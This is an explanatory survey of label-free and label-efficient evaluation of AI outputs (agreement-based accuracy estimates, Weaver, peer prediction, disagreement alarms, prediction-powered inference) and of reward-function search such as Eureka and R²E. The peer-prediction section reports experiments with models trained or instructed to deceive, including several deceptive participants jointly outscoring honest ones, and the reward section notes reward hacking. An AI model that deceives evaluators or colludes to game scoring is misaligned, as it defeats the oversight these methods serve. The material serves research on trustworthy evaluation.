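Developers usually measure an evaluator's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with known answers. When there are none, they can measure agreement instead. Majority voting by one model only shows how consistent that model is. Comparing several different evaluators can reveal more, because how often each pair agrees depends on how accurate they are. If the evaluators don't share mistakes, developers can use these agreement rates to estimate each one's accuracy without labels. If they might share mistakes, developers need some ground-truth labels. Adding a judge's verdicts can reduce the number of labels needed, but only by a limited amount.

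### Working out accuracy from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often clinicians made errors in patient records when nobody knew the true facts. The method starts with a guess at the true answers and estimates each clinician's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

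For three judges answering yes-or-no questions, a short formula does the same job. Assume that half the right answers are "yes", that each judge is equally accurate on both kinds of question, and that the judges make their mistakes independently. Two judges with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Now write each judge's edge over guessing as e = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The formula becomes

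2 × agreement − 1 = e₁e₂.

Suppose the first and second judges agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve the first judge and dividing by the other leaves only the first judge's edge:

e₁² = (e₁e₂)(e₁e₃) / (e₂e₃) = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

The first judge's edge is 0.8, so its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for the second judge and 70% for the third.

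However, −0.8 also squares to 0.64, so the mirror-image accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit the agreement rates equally well. CCS likewise does not identify which group of answers is true. One question with a known answer is usually enough to choose between the two solutions. If all three judges answer it correctly, that result has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50 under the first solution and 0.006 under the mirror image. A developer who labels one random question and picks the likelier solution will be right about 90% of the time, so a few more labels are worth having.

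The formula fails badly when judges share mistakes. Suppose the first judge is still 90% accurate, but the second and third are copies of one judge that is 80% accurate. The copies agree with the first judge 74% of the time and with each other 100% of the time. The formula gives e₁² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 1, so e₁ = 0.48 and the first judge appears to be 74% accurate. For each copy, it gives e² = 0.48 × 1 / 0.48 = 1, or 100% accuracy. The formula therefore ranks the best judge last, and more unlabelled questions won't expose the error because the wrong accuracies fit the agreement rates exactly.

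With a fourth judge, the developer has six agreement rates and only four unknown accuracies, so they can check whether any set of accuracies explains all six rates. If two of the judges were copies and the others were independent, no set would. But the check can't detect a mistaken belief that all the judges share. If every judge gives the answer a well-informed person would believe, apart from its own random errors, the check will pass, and the estimated "accuracies" will measure agreement with that person rather than with the truth.

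### Weighting weak evaluators

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to reward models and judges. Its system, Weaver, picks one of the 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B writes to each question. First, 33 reward models and judges score every answer. Weaver turns each score into a pass or a fail and drops the least informative evaluators. It then uses the agreement rate of every remaining pair to estimate how often each evaluator passes right answers and how often it fails wrong ones.

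These estimates determine how much each verdict counts. Suppose the 90% judge from the example passes an answer and the 80% and 70% judges fail it. A simple vote would reject the answer two to one. If right and wrong answers are equally common, weighting the verdicts by accuracy gives odds of 9 × 1/4 × 3/7 = 0.96 that the answer is right, or a probability of 49%.

On four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, Weaver's choices were right 87.7% of the time on average. The Llama model's first answer was right 68.4% of the time and its majority answer 72.2%. Answers chosen by averaging the scores of the ten reward models that ranked highest on RewardBench were right 69.1% of the time. A perfect evaluator would have reached only 91.9%, because for some questions none of the 100 answers was right.

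Weaver uses ground-truth labels to estimate what share of answers are right and to set each evaluator's cut-off between pass and fail. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe using the answers to 1% of the test questions, or about five to ten questions. In a separate comparison, Weaver averaged 84.5% with 1% of the answers and 87.5% with 5%, so the headline result looks closer to the 5% result. With every cut-off set at 0.5, it averaged 79.0%. The researchers also tried fitting separate weights to easy and hard questions, which they sorted by the proportion of sampled answers that were right. Measuring that proportion also requires ground-truth labels. The reward models in the pool had been trained on labels before Weaver used them.

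Even so, agreement made a small number of labels much more useful. When the researchers instead fitted the weights directly to 1% of the labels, accuracy dropped by 20.1% on average compared with using all the labels. A few known answers can supply the few figures that agreement rates don't determine, though they are not enough to establish the accuracy of 33 evaluators on their own.

Weaver assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent once we know whether an answer is right, but the researchers' own results suggest that this isn't quite true. Adding evaluators helped less and less, which they attribute partly to biases that the evaluators share on hard questions. Weaver also relies on most of its evaluators being better than chance, because their votes would fit the model equally well if right and wrong were swapped.

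Running dozens of large evaluators on every answer takes a lot of compute. The researchers therefore trained one small model, with about 400 million parameters, to predict Weaver's estimated probability that an answer is right. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the compute needed for checking by 99.97%. The targets are pseudo-labels, so the small model would also learn any mistake that most of the evaluators share.

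### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Weaver works with pass-or-fail verdicts, but longer answers contain more information than that. Peer prediction is a family of methods for getting honest reports from people when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant receives

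score = ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer).

If reading the second answer raises the probability of the first from 10% to 30%, the score is ln 3, or about 1.10. The method adds up these scores over every pair of participants and every expert. A well-informed answer should help predict other answers, including wrong ones, because someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess where others will make mistakes.

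For example, if two participants answer balanced yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 90% and 80% and agree 74% of the time, an expert that knows this raises the probability of a matching answer from 50% to 74%. The first participant gains ln(0.74/0.5) = 0.39 when the answers match and loses ln(0.5/0.26) = 0.65 when they don't, for an average gain of 0.12. If the first participant reverses all its answers, the two match only 26% of the time and its average falls to −0.38.

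Qiu and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. If all the participants and experts share the same beliefs about how the answers are related, it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, meaning that nobody can raise their expected score by being the only one to change strategy. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score, but another can give the same score. If both participants in the example reverse their answers, they again agree 74% of the time and each averages 0.12. As with the mirror image in the three-judge example, the scores alone can't rule this out.

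Models trained on different data will have different beliefs, so a second theorem allows beliefs to vary within limits. Honesty is then nearly an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, but the number required can be large. If the two constants that bound the variation add up to 2, the theorem requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts to guarantee, with 95% probability, that dishonesty on a four-option question gains less than 0.1. The main training experiment had four participants and one expert, so the experiments support the method much more than this theorem does.

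In that experiment, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, then answered varied questions, with a model of only 135 million parameters as the expert. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and used DPO to train the model from the first step on 120,000 such pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. The result is impressive for such a small expert, although three of the four copies were trying to answer honestly.

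Small experts also did well at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. Ordinary judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so its predictions depend more on what it reads, and a misleading answer lowers the participant's score more.

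The results were less encouraging in tests of whether the scores picked out correct answers. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and correctness, for experts or judges of different sizes.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
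| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The researchers note that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome tend to be small, but that doesn't explain a negative correlation. Their account of why weak experts work doesn't explain it either, because if a strong expert needs no help, the scores should be close to zero. Across groups of mathematics questions, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80, but it was 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

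A developer therefore has to choose the expert carefully. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several on a small set of tasks with known answers, as they did, so choosing the expert requires labels even though the scoring does not. On tasks beyond human ability, the developer would have to hope that the best expert on easier tasks is also the best on the harder ones.

Collusion is the main unsolved problem, and the theorems only cover a participant that changes strategy alone. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter expert and four Llama participants, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The deceptive participants followed similar instructions to deceive but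 did not coordinate. Copies of one model could produce the same effect by accident, because they are likely to share false beliefs.

### Alarms that need no answers

Estimating accuracy from agreement requires assumptions about how errors are related. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, avoids these assumptions by checking only whether all the judges could be as accurate as the developer requires.

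Suppose two judges each give pass-or-fail verdicts on 100 answers and disagree on 30. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of those 30, so at least one of them has made 15 or more mistakes. They can't both be more than 85% accurate. If the developer requires every judge to be at least 90% accurate, this much disagreement should trigger an alarm. The alarm can't be false as long as each answer is either right or wrong, regardless of how the judges' errors are related.

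When there are more than two possible verdicts, Corrada-Emmanuel frames the problem as linear programming, which searches for numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints. A program goes through every possible split of the correct answers among the verdicts. For each split, it works out how many verdicts each judge could have got right. For example, if a judge chose "A is better" for only 5 of 25 pairs, and A was better in all 25, the judge was right at most 5 times. The alarm goes off only if no split lets every judge meet the requirement.

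The alarm can't identify which judge has failed, because that may depend on the unknown answers. It also misses any mistake that all the judges make. Two judges that disagree on 10 answers out of 100 could both be 95% accurate, or they could both be wrong on 40 of the answers they agree on and be only 55% accurate. The method uses no labels, but a person has to choose the required accuracy and decide that the questions have right answers.

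The paper's demonstration is flawed. GPT-4 and a panel of people each graded 25 pairs of chatbot answers as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off when both graders are required to be at least 50% accurate on every type of verdict. But the panel's verdicts are one possible set of right answers. If they were right, the panel would be perfectly accurate, and by the paper's own counts GPT-4 would have correctly graded 3 of 4 wins for A, 10 of 18 wins for B and all 3 ties. Both graders would meet the requirement, so the alarm should not go off.

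The same reasoning gives a quick check on any such alarm. Any one of the judges could be entirely correct, so an alarm is justified only if some other judge fails the requirement no matter which judge we treat as perfect. This will rarely happen if the requirement is modest and the judges mostly agree. The method is more useful for strict requirements, such as a pair of safety monitors that should each be 99% accurate.

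### Correcting a judge with a few labels

Developers can often collect some ground-truth labels and many more judge verdicts. Using the verdicts alone is risky even when the judge is fairly accurate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows this with an extreme case. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy and grades other models by whether they match its answers. Two models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, and some that it gets wrong. The first is 85% accurate. It matches the judge on the 80% of questions that both get right and the 15% that both get wrong, so it scores 95%. The second is 95% accurate but scores only 85%, because it disagrees with the judge on the 15% of questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

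Real models aren't ordered this neatly, but the effect can still be strong. Dorner and colleagues used a Llama 3 model to grade the ten best models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The Llama model was 79% accurate on MMLU, and using it as the grader changed the ranking of the ten models considerably.

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels on a random sample to correct a judge's average. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 responses from a policy. People check 100 of them at random and find 70 correct, while the judge passes 78 of the same 100. The judge seems to overstate the share of correct responses by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 72%. The correction applies to the average and doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, so it can measure how good the policy is but doesn't make the judge a better reward model.

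The amount of labelling this saves depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. For each labelled response, let s be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let j be 1 if the judge passes it and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are so many unlabelled responses that we know the judge's average verdict, J, almost exactly. With n labels, the estimate is

average of s − λ(j − J),

where λ sets how much use we make of the judge. At λ = 1 this is the correction just described, and at λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The variance of the estimate is

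(Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, j) + λ² Var(j)) / n.

This is smallest at λ = Cov(s, j) / Var(j), where it equals

Var(s) (1 − ρ²) / n,

and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Without the judge, the variance would be Var(s)/n. The judge therefore makes n labels as useful as n/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.6, 1 − ρ² is 0.64, so 640 labels do the work of 1,000. If there are only 6,400 unlabelled verdicts, the 640 labels do the work of about 950.

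Extra verdicts from the judge can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. The remaining uncertainty is about the judge's bias, which we can estimate only from labelled responses. Needing a tenth as many labels would require a correlation of about 0.95.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better than this when both the verdicts and the true scores are pass-or-fail and the labelled responses are a random sample. They also show that the squared correlation, ρ², is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model's responses are right. Such a judge can't cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

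To see why, suppose 90 of 100 responses are right and a judge's verdicts are 90% accurate. The judge might pass every response. It would make 10 mistakes, but its verdicts would be unrelated to the truth and would save no labels. Or it might catch all 10 wrong responses and also fail 10 right ones. It would still make 10 mistakes, but the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth, ρ², would be 0.44, so each label would be worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. Because the model's failures are rare, a judge that makes as many mistakes as the model can't cleanly separate wrong responses from right ones.

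Comparing the judge's accuracy with the model's makes most sense when judging a response is about as hard as producing it. If judging is easier, the judge may make fewer mistakes than the model, and the factor-of-two limit on label savings rises. In a more general version of the theorem, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four. For example, checking a Countdown solution is much easier than finding one, so the factor-of-two limit needn't apply. The limit is most likely to apply to new models that are better than any available judge, and labels are also hardest to get for these models.

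The measured savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, the limit calculated from the observed correlation stayed below a factor of two, even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama 3 70B. The only exceptions were the strongest judges grading the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4's verdicts replaced those of experts comparing chatbot answers, the limit came close to two for some models but never exceeded it. These models are old, but the theorem depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's, not on how capable either one is.

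Dorner and colleagues also replaced Llama 3.1 405B's pass-or-fail verdicts with the probability it gave to each answer. This always increased the saving a little. The saving slightly exceeded a factor of two when the judge graded Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. Their theorem for probability scores is narrower because it covers prediction-powered inference but not every unbiased method.

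Another option is to divide the responses into groups, for example by the judge's confidence, and correct each group separately. The limit still depends on the correlation within each group. In the researchers' tests, this method rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half compared with dividing the labels in the same way and ignoring the judge.

These results also apply to people. If the majority vote of crowd workers is less accurate than the model they are grading, it can at most double the value of a set of expert labels. Adding workers raises that limit only if it makes the majority more accurate.

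### Estimating and bounding a judge's error rates

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a model fails rarely enough to release. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use human labels to estimate two error rates for the judge: the share t of real failures that it flags and the share f of good responses that it wrongly flags. If the highest acceptable failure rate is α, a model exactly at that limit would have a flagged rate of

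f + (t − f)α.

With t = 80%, f = 10% and α = 10%, this is 17%. The model passes if the judge flags clearly less than 17% of a large set of responses. The test sets the margin based on the uncertainty in the estimates of t and f, so that a model at the limit passes at most, say, 5% of the time.

This allowance can cancel the entire benefit of using the judge. Suppose the developer has human labels on 20 failures and 180 good responses, and judge verdicts on 10,000 more responses. The table shows how low the estimated failure rate must be for the model to pass, calculated with Feng and colleagues' formula. The first row gives the threshold for a comparable test that uses only the 200 human labels.

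| Test | Estimated failure rate must be below |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 6.5% |
| Judge with t = 80%, f = 10% | 4.7% |
| Judge with t = 95%, f = 2% | 8.0% |
| Judge with t = 80%, f = 10%, both known exactly | 9.1% |

A good model is less likely to pass with the weaker judge than if the developer had ignored the judge, and more likely to pass with the stronger one. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which a judge helps, and find that tests based on prediction-powered inference are usually more likely than their own test to pass a good model. In defense of their method, they say it shows the developer what kind of mistakes the judge makes, which helps in choosing a better judge.

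*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the combination that makes all the human labels and judge verdicts most probable. With few human labels, the best-fitting error rates can be implausible, so the method uses those labels to restrict each error rate to an interval that has a 75% probability of containing the true rate.

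This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as prediction-powered inference. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. Splitting the responses into groups by the judge's confidence lowered the error by up to about 30%, equivalent to having roughly 40% more labels. These are the best cases, mostly with few labels. The method accepts a small bias in return for less variance, so the theorem about unbiased methods doesn't cover it. The researchers also acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover using the same labels both to set the ranges and to fit the model.

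Their analysis shows that labels would be more informative if the judge's error rates were known in advance. With N judge verdicts and n labels, each label would be as informative as 1 + (N/n)ρ² labels, a number that keeps growing as verdicts accumulate. At ρ = 0.6, 640 labels and 6,400 verdicts would be equivalent to about 2,900 labels, compared with 950 when the developer has to estimate the judge's bias from the same labels.

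A wrong error rate biases the estimated failure rate, and collecting more verdicts doesn't reduce that bias. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time and the judge flags 17% of its responses, as in the earlier example. A developer who believes that f is 12% instead of 10% would estimate a failure rate of (0.17 − 0.12) / (0.80 − 0.12), or 7.4%. Error rates measured on one model's responses may easily be off by this much for another model, because a judge's bias can vary a lot between models. Training a policy on the judge's verdicts is also likely to change the error rates, because it favours responses that the judge wrongly passes. The developer would therefore need fresh labels after training.

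## Searching for a reward function by evolution and program search

The evaluators described so far learn to score outputs from labels or some substitute for labels. A developer can instead propose many reward functions, train a policy on each, and keep the functions whose policies do best. This avoids labelling individual outputs, but someone still has to supply a fitness function for comparing the policies. In most published work, the fitness function is a program written by people who already knew how to recognise success.

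### The two loops

The inner loop trains a policy on one candidate reward, using ordinary reinforcement learning. The outer loop scores the trained policy with the fitness function, drops the worse candidate rewards, and creates new ones by changing or combining the better ones. The policy never receives the fitness score during training, so the fitness function affects it only through the choice of reward. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes the same two loops in searches for other things, such as a learning algorithm's settings.

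Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the goal of the search. The optimal reward is

r* = the r in R that maximises the average of F(h),

where R is the set of reward functions the search can choose from, h is everything that happens while a particular agent learns from r in a randomly drawn environment, and F is the fitness function. Fitness covers the agent's whole lifetime, including the mistakes it makes while learning.

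A developer could use fitness as the reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) that the optimal reward can never do worse than this on average, because R, the space of reward functions being searched, includes the fitness-based reward. That guarantee assumes a complete search, and a search that tries 80 programs out of infinitely many may well miss the best one.

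### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

Real agents have limited time and learn by trial and error, so a reward other than fitness may teach them faster. An agent that could work out the best behaviour immediately would need only fitness as its reward.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated animal on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by 1 for each step on which the animal isn't hungry, and eating keeps it from being hungry for one step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal can't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a fixed value to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

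| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward slightly penalizes thirst, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. The animal learns by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action and passes that information back one step at a time. With a fitness-based reward, the animal can't learn that drinking is useful until the value of eating has spread back from the food to the water. The thirst penalty lets it learn this sooner because drinking immediately increases its reward.

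The size of the penalty matters because it determines how much a drink is worth relative to a meal. The effect of a drink lasts about 10 steps on average and raises the reward by 0.04 per step, so a drink is worth about 0.4. A meal raises the reward from −0.01 to 0.5 for one step, a gain of 0.51. The animal has a reason to drink, but a meal is worth more. Some of the other rewards made relief from thirst so valuable that the animal rarely ate. This is reward hacking, and the outer loop rejects these rewards because the animal's fitness is low.

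Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, here or in RLHF, but here it can change how quickly the animal finds that behaviour. The best fitness-based reward gave hungry states a small negative value, and it did far better than the best one that gave them zero. The animal's initial estimates were close to zero, so when its actions brought negative rewards, untried actions looked better and it explored more.

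The best reward also depends on the circumstances in which the agent learns. In another experiment, the animal had to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes held food throughout its life of 10,000 steps. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and food appeared only halfway through. The best reward in the second version favoured opening boxes from the start, so the animal had already practised when the food arrived. The optimal rewards differed even though the boxes worked the same way in both versions. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) treats the subject as designing rewards for "bounded agents". A reward found by search partly makes up for the limits of one learner, so it may suit another less well.

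### Inherited networks, evolved programs and gradients

David Ackley and Michael Littman evolved rewards in 1991. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) reports that each agent in that work inherited two neural networks. One turned the agent's situation into a reward and stayed fixed for life, while the other chose actions and learned from those rewards. Mutations changed the inherited rewards from one generation to the next, so rewards that taught useful behaviour could spread.

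Muszyński and colleagues ran a search small enough to check completely. They divided the screen of the video game Pong into three zones and gave a reward of 0 or 1 for the ball being in each, which allowed eight possible reward functions. After every million training steps, they tested the policies on three goals, dropped the worst reward for each goal, and added new ones. For winning, the search settled on rewarding the agent only when the ball was behind the opponent's paddle. For losing, it settled on a reward of zero everywhere. An agent learns nothing from that reward but loses anyway, so a reward can have a high fitness score without describing the goal.

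Trying every reward function soon becomes impractical. The box experiment already had 54,000 candidates. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) replaced exhaustive search with genetic programming and found rewards that helped agents learn better than the natural task-based reward. Genetic programming evolves small programs, often stored as trees of instructions. One parent might be "if thirsty, −0.05; otherwise −0.01" and another "if a box is half open, 0.2; otherwise 0". Crossover could replace the −0.01 in the first program with the whole of the second, so that the animal is rewarded for opening boxes only when it isn't thirsty. Mutation could change −0.05 to −0.1. The resulting program is easier for people to read than a neural network.

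If the reward is a neural network with thousands of weights, random mutations are a slow way to improve it. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, used calculus instead. A reward weight η affects fitness only by changing the policy's weights θ, so by the chain rule

dF/dη = dF/dθ × dθ/dη.

Suppose that increasing the reward for drinking by 1 makes the next training update move one policy weight by an extra 0.1, and fitness rises by 2 for each unit that weight moves. The product, 0.2, is positive, so the method increases the reward for drinking. The policy and the reward can improve together, without training a new policy for each candidate reward. But the calculation covers only the next update, so it may miss benefits that arrive much later, such as those of practising with empty boxes. The method also used the task's own reward as the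 fitness, so it needs a task that already has a reward.

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes reward functions. Policies train on the proposed functions, and the proposer is rewarded according to how well those policies do on a validation set. Validation and test performance rose together on simulated household tasks and mathematics, so the proposer was not just fitting the validation set. On mathematics, the researchers report that the proposer came to rely mainly on the reward for a correct final answer, which developers already use. The search still needs validation tasks where success can be checked.

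### One round of Eureka

Eureka (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) has a language model write reward functions as Python programs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods and includes one real round of Eureka on a simulated task where a robot must press a button.

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the environment's source code, with any existing reward function removed.
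2. It writes eight reward functions, and all eight pass a check for coding errors.
3. A separate policy trains on each function for 1 million steps.
4. The fitness function measures how often each policy succeeds. The best succeeds 89% of the time and the worst never does.
5. Eureka keeps only the best function. It gives the language model that function's results, along with statistics on how each part of the reward changed during training, and the model writes a revised version.

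The statistics help because a success rate alone doesn't show what went wrong. The rewards in this run had parts for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred. If the reaching part rises early in training but the pressing part stays near zero, the robot has probably learned to hover beside the button. The language model can then give more weight to pressing.

A reward with several parts also helps the policy start learning. Suppose an untrained robot presses the button by accident once in 10,000 attempts. If success is the only reward, there is a 90% chance that the robot gets no reward in its first 1,000 attempts. A reward for moving closer to the button gives the robot something to learn from immediately.

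Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. This result inspired much of the later work. They compared the best of many candidates, chosen by the fitness function, with a single existing human reward for each task, so the result doesn't show that a language model writes better rewards than an expert who gets as many tries.

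Eureka needs no preference labels, but it does need a success measure. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) identifies this as its main limitation, because people have to define good performance in advance. The measure can also label outcomes automatically, so testing 80 candidates on 100 attempts each produces 8,000 outcome labels without human labeling.

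Training the policies usually takes most of the compute. A method called CARD reduces this by first checking, on recorded behaviour, that each candidate reward scores successful attempts above failed ones. This can rule out bad rewards quickly, but a reward that ranks behaviour correctly may still be slow to learn from, so the candidates that pass still have to be tested by training.

### REvolve, RF-Agent and R²E

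REvolve (Hazra et al., 2025) evolves a population of reward functions by combining and mutating them, with human preferences as the measure of fitness. People compare the behaviour of policies trained on different rewards, and their comparisons determine each reward's Elo rating. Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry scores in different units, in which a 200-point lead means a 76% chance of being preferred.

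Using human preferences to search for a reward program is useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a program to measure it. The preference labels are used to choose which candidate programs to keep, rather than to train a reward model as in RLHF. Because the programs supply the detailed scores, a few comparisons may be enough. But if no candidate rewards a quality that people care about, their comparisons can't select for it until the language model proposes a program that does.

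RF-Agent changes how the search decides what to try next. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, in which each reward function is a node in a tree and its revisions are branches. Eureka always continues from the latest winner, while a tree search can return to an older idea. In the usual form of the method, it follows the branch with the highest value of

average score + c √(ln N / n),

where N is the total number of visits, n is the number of visits to that branch, and c sets how much to explore. Suppose one branch has averaged 0.8 over ten visits and another 0.6 over two. With c = 0.5, their values are 1.05 and 1.16, so the search tries the weaker branch again because it has explored it so little.

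Eureka bases each revision on the best reward from the latest round, even when an earlier reward did better. If the best reward in one round succeeds 89% of the time and the best in the next only 60%, Eureka revises the 60% version. R²E (Chang, Liu and colleagues, *R2E*, 2026) addresses this by keeping the five best rewards found so far and adding a new one only if it beats the worst of them.

After an initial round without roles, R²E gives the language model three sets of instructions. As the "Explorer", it looks for unfamiliar kinds of reward. As the "Guardian", it makes cautious repairs to the current best, such as rescaling a part that dominates the rest. As the "Evolver", it combines two rewards from the pool and varies the result. Each round produces 16 candidates. The Explorer writes 12 of them in the second round and none by the fifth, while the Guardian and Evolver go from 2 each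 to 8 each.

On a task in which a robot hand turns an object, the Explorer's candidates scored 4.9 on average and the Guardian's 18.8. The Explorer's average is low because most new ideas fail, but a search needs only a few of them to succeed. On a task with two robot hands, no candidate in the initial round worked, and the Explorer found the first one that did.

Chang and colleagues report that R²E beat Eureka, RF-Agent and a version of REvolve without human feedback. Scores were scaled so that the expert-written reward gets 1 and a reward given only for success gets 0. Across six tasks, R²E averaged 2.49, compared with 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka. More than half of R²E's average comes from a cabinet task on which the expert's reward did very badly. Without that task, R²E's lead is much smaller, with an average of 1.36 compared with 1.26 for RF-Agent and 1.13 for Eureka.

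With a pool of 16 places instead of 5, the score on a task in which a four-legged robot runs forward fell from 7.3 to 3.8, because the search more often built on mediocre rewards. The researchers tested pool sizes on some of the same tasks they used for the main results, so their choice of 5 may slightly inflate those results. Success on a pen-handling task rose with more rounds, from 39% after one round to 90% after five and 92% after seven.

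### Letting a model supply the fitness

A search without a preset success measure needs another source of fitness scores. In Cardenoso and Caarls's LEARN-Opt, a language model writes both the rewards and the performance measures from a person's written description of the task and the robot. RDA instead shows a vision-language model images of the policy at work and uses the model's rating of how fully the policy completed the task.

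These methods come closest to searching without labels, but they expose the search to the model's mistakes. If the model rates a walking policy as good whenever the robot's body keeps moving forward, the search may choose a reward that teaches the robot to slide on its side. Trying more candidates increases this risk, for the same reason that best-of-n sampling eventually over-optimises a reward model. Images also leave out quantities such as how hard a robot is pressing.

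Cardenoso and Caarls found that the average candidate failed and that finding good ones took several runs. A developer therefore depends heavily on the fitness function to pick out the few good candidates. Checking the winner's behaviour by hand requires far fewer human judgments than labelling every candidate, but it can only reject a bad winner, not recover a good candidate that the search has discarded.

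### Rubrics and judge prompts

A search like Eureka's also works for training language models. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies one to mathematics. In each of five rounds, a language model writes ten reward programs, and each program is used to train a policy on GSM8K for 500 steps. Screening all 50 programs takes 25,000 training steps, which would require far more compute with a large policy.

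Searching over the instructions given to a judge can be much cheaper, because a developer can test new instructions on existing labels without training a policy. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, search for a "meta-rubric", a general guide that tells a judge how to write a rubric for each pair of answers. The judge gives each criterion k a weight w and a verdict v from −2 to 2, and the preference score is

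s = (sum of w_k v_k) / (sum of w_k).

If one answer about stale bread is much more accurate (weight 3, verdict 2) but slightly less clear (weight 1, verdict −1), its score is (6 − 1) / 4 = 1.25.

The search starts from a meta-rubric written by experts. A smaller language model proposes changes by adding, deleting or rewriting criteria. The judge then applies each new version to about 2,000 pairs of answers with human preference labels. A version's fitness is the proportion of pairs on which the judge agrees with the human label. The search keeps the versions with the highest fitness, and the smaller model edits them again. The smaller model is also trained on its most successful edits, because most edits from an untrained model make the rubric worse.

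The smaller model receives only the overall accuracy of each version, never the labelled pairs. This makes it hard to write criteria that fit particular examples, since one accuracy figure on 2,000 pairs carries at most 11 bits of information. But the search can still favour versions that score well by chance. At 85% accuracy, the standard error on 2,000 pairs is about 0.8 points, so the best of many edits may score a point or so too high. Jia and colleagues tested the finished system on four benchmarks that didn't include these pairs, so this error can't inflate its benchmark scores.

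This uses 2,000 labels efficiently because they adjust a short text instead of billions of weights. The judge otherwise relies on what it already knows, including whatever it learned from human preferences in earlier training. Jia and colleagues separately trained policies with their system and report steady gains over an ordinary reward model, but they guided the search only by agreement with the labels, not by training results.

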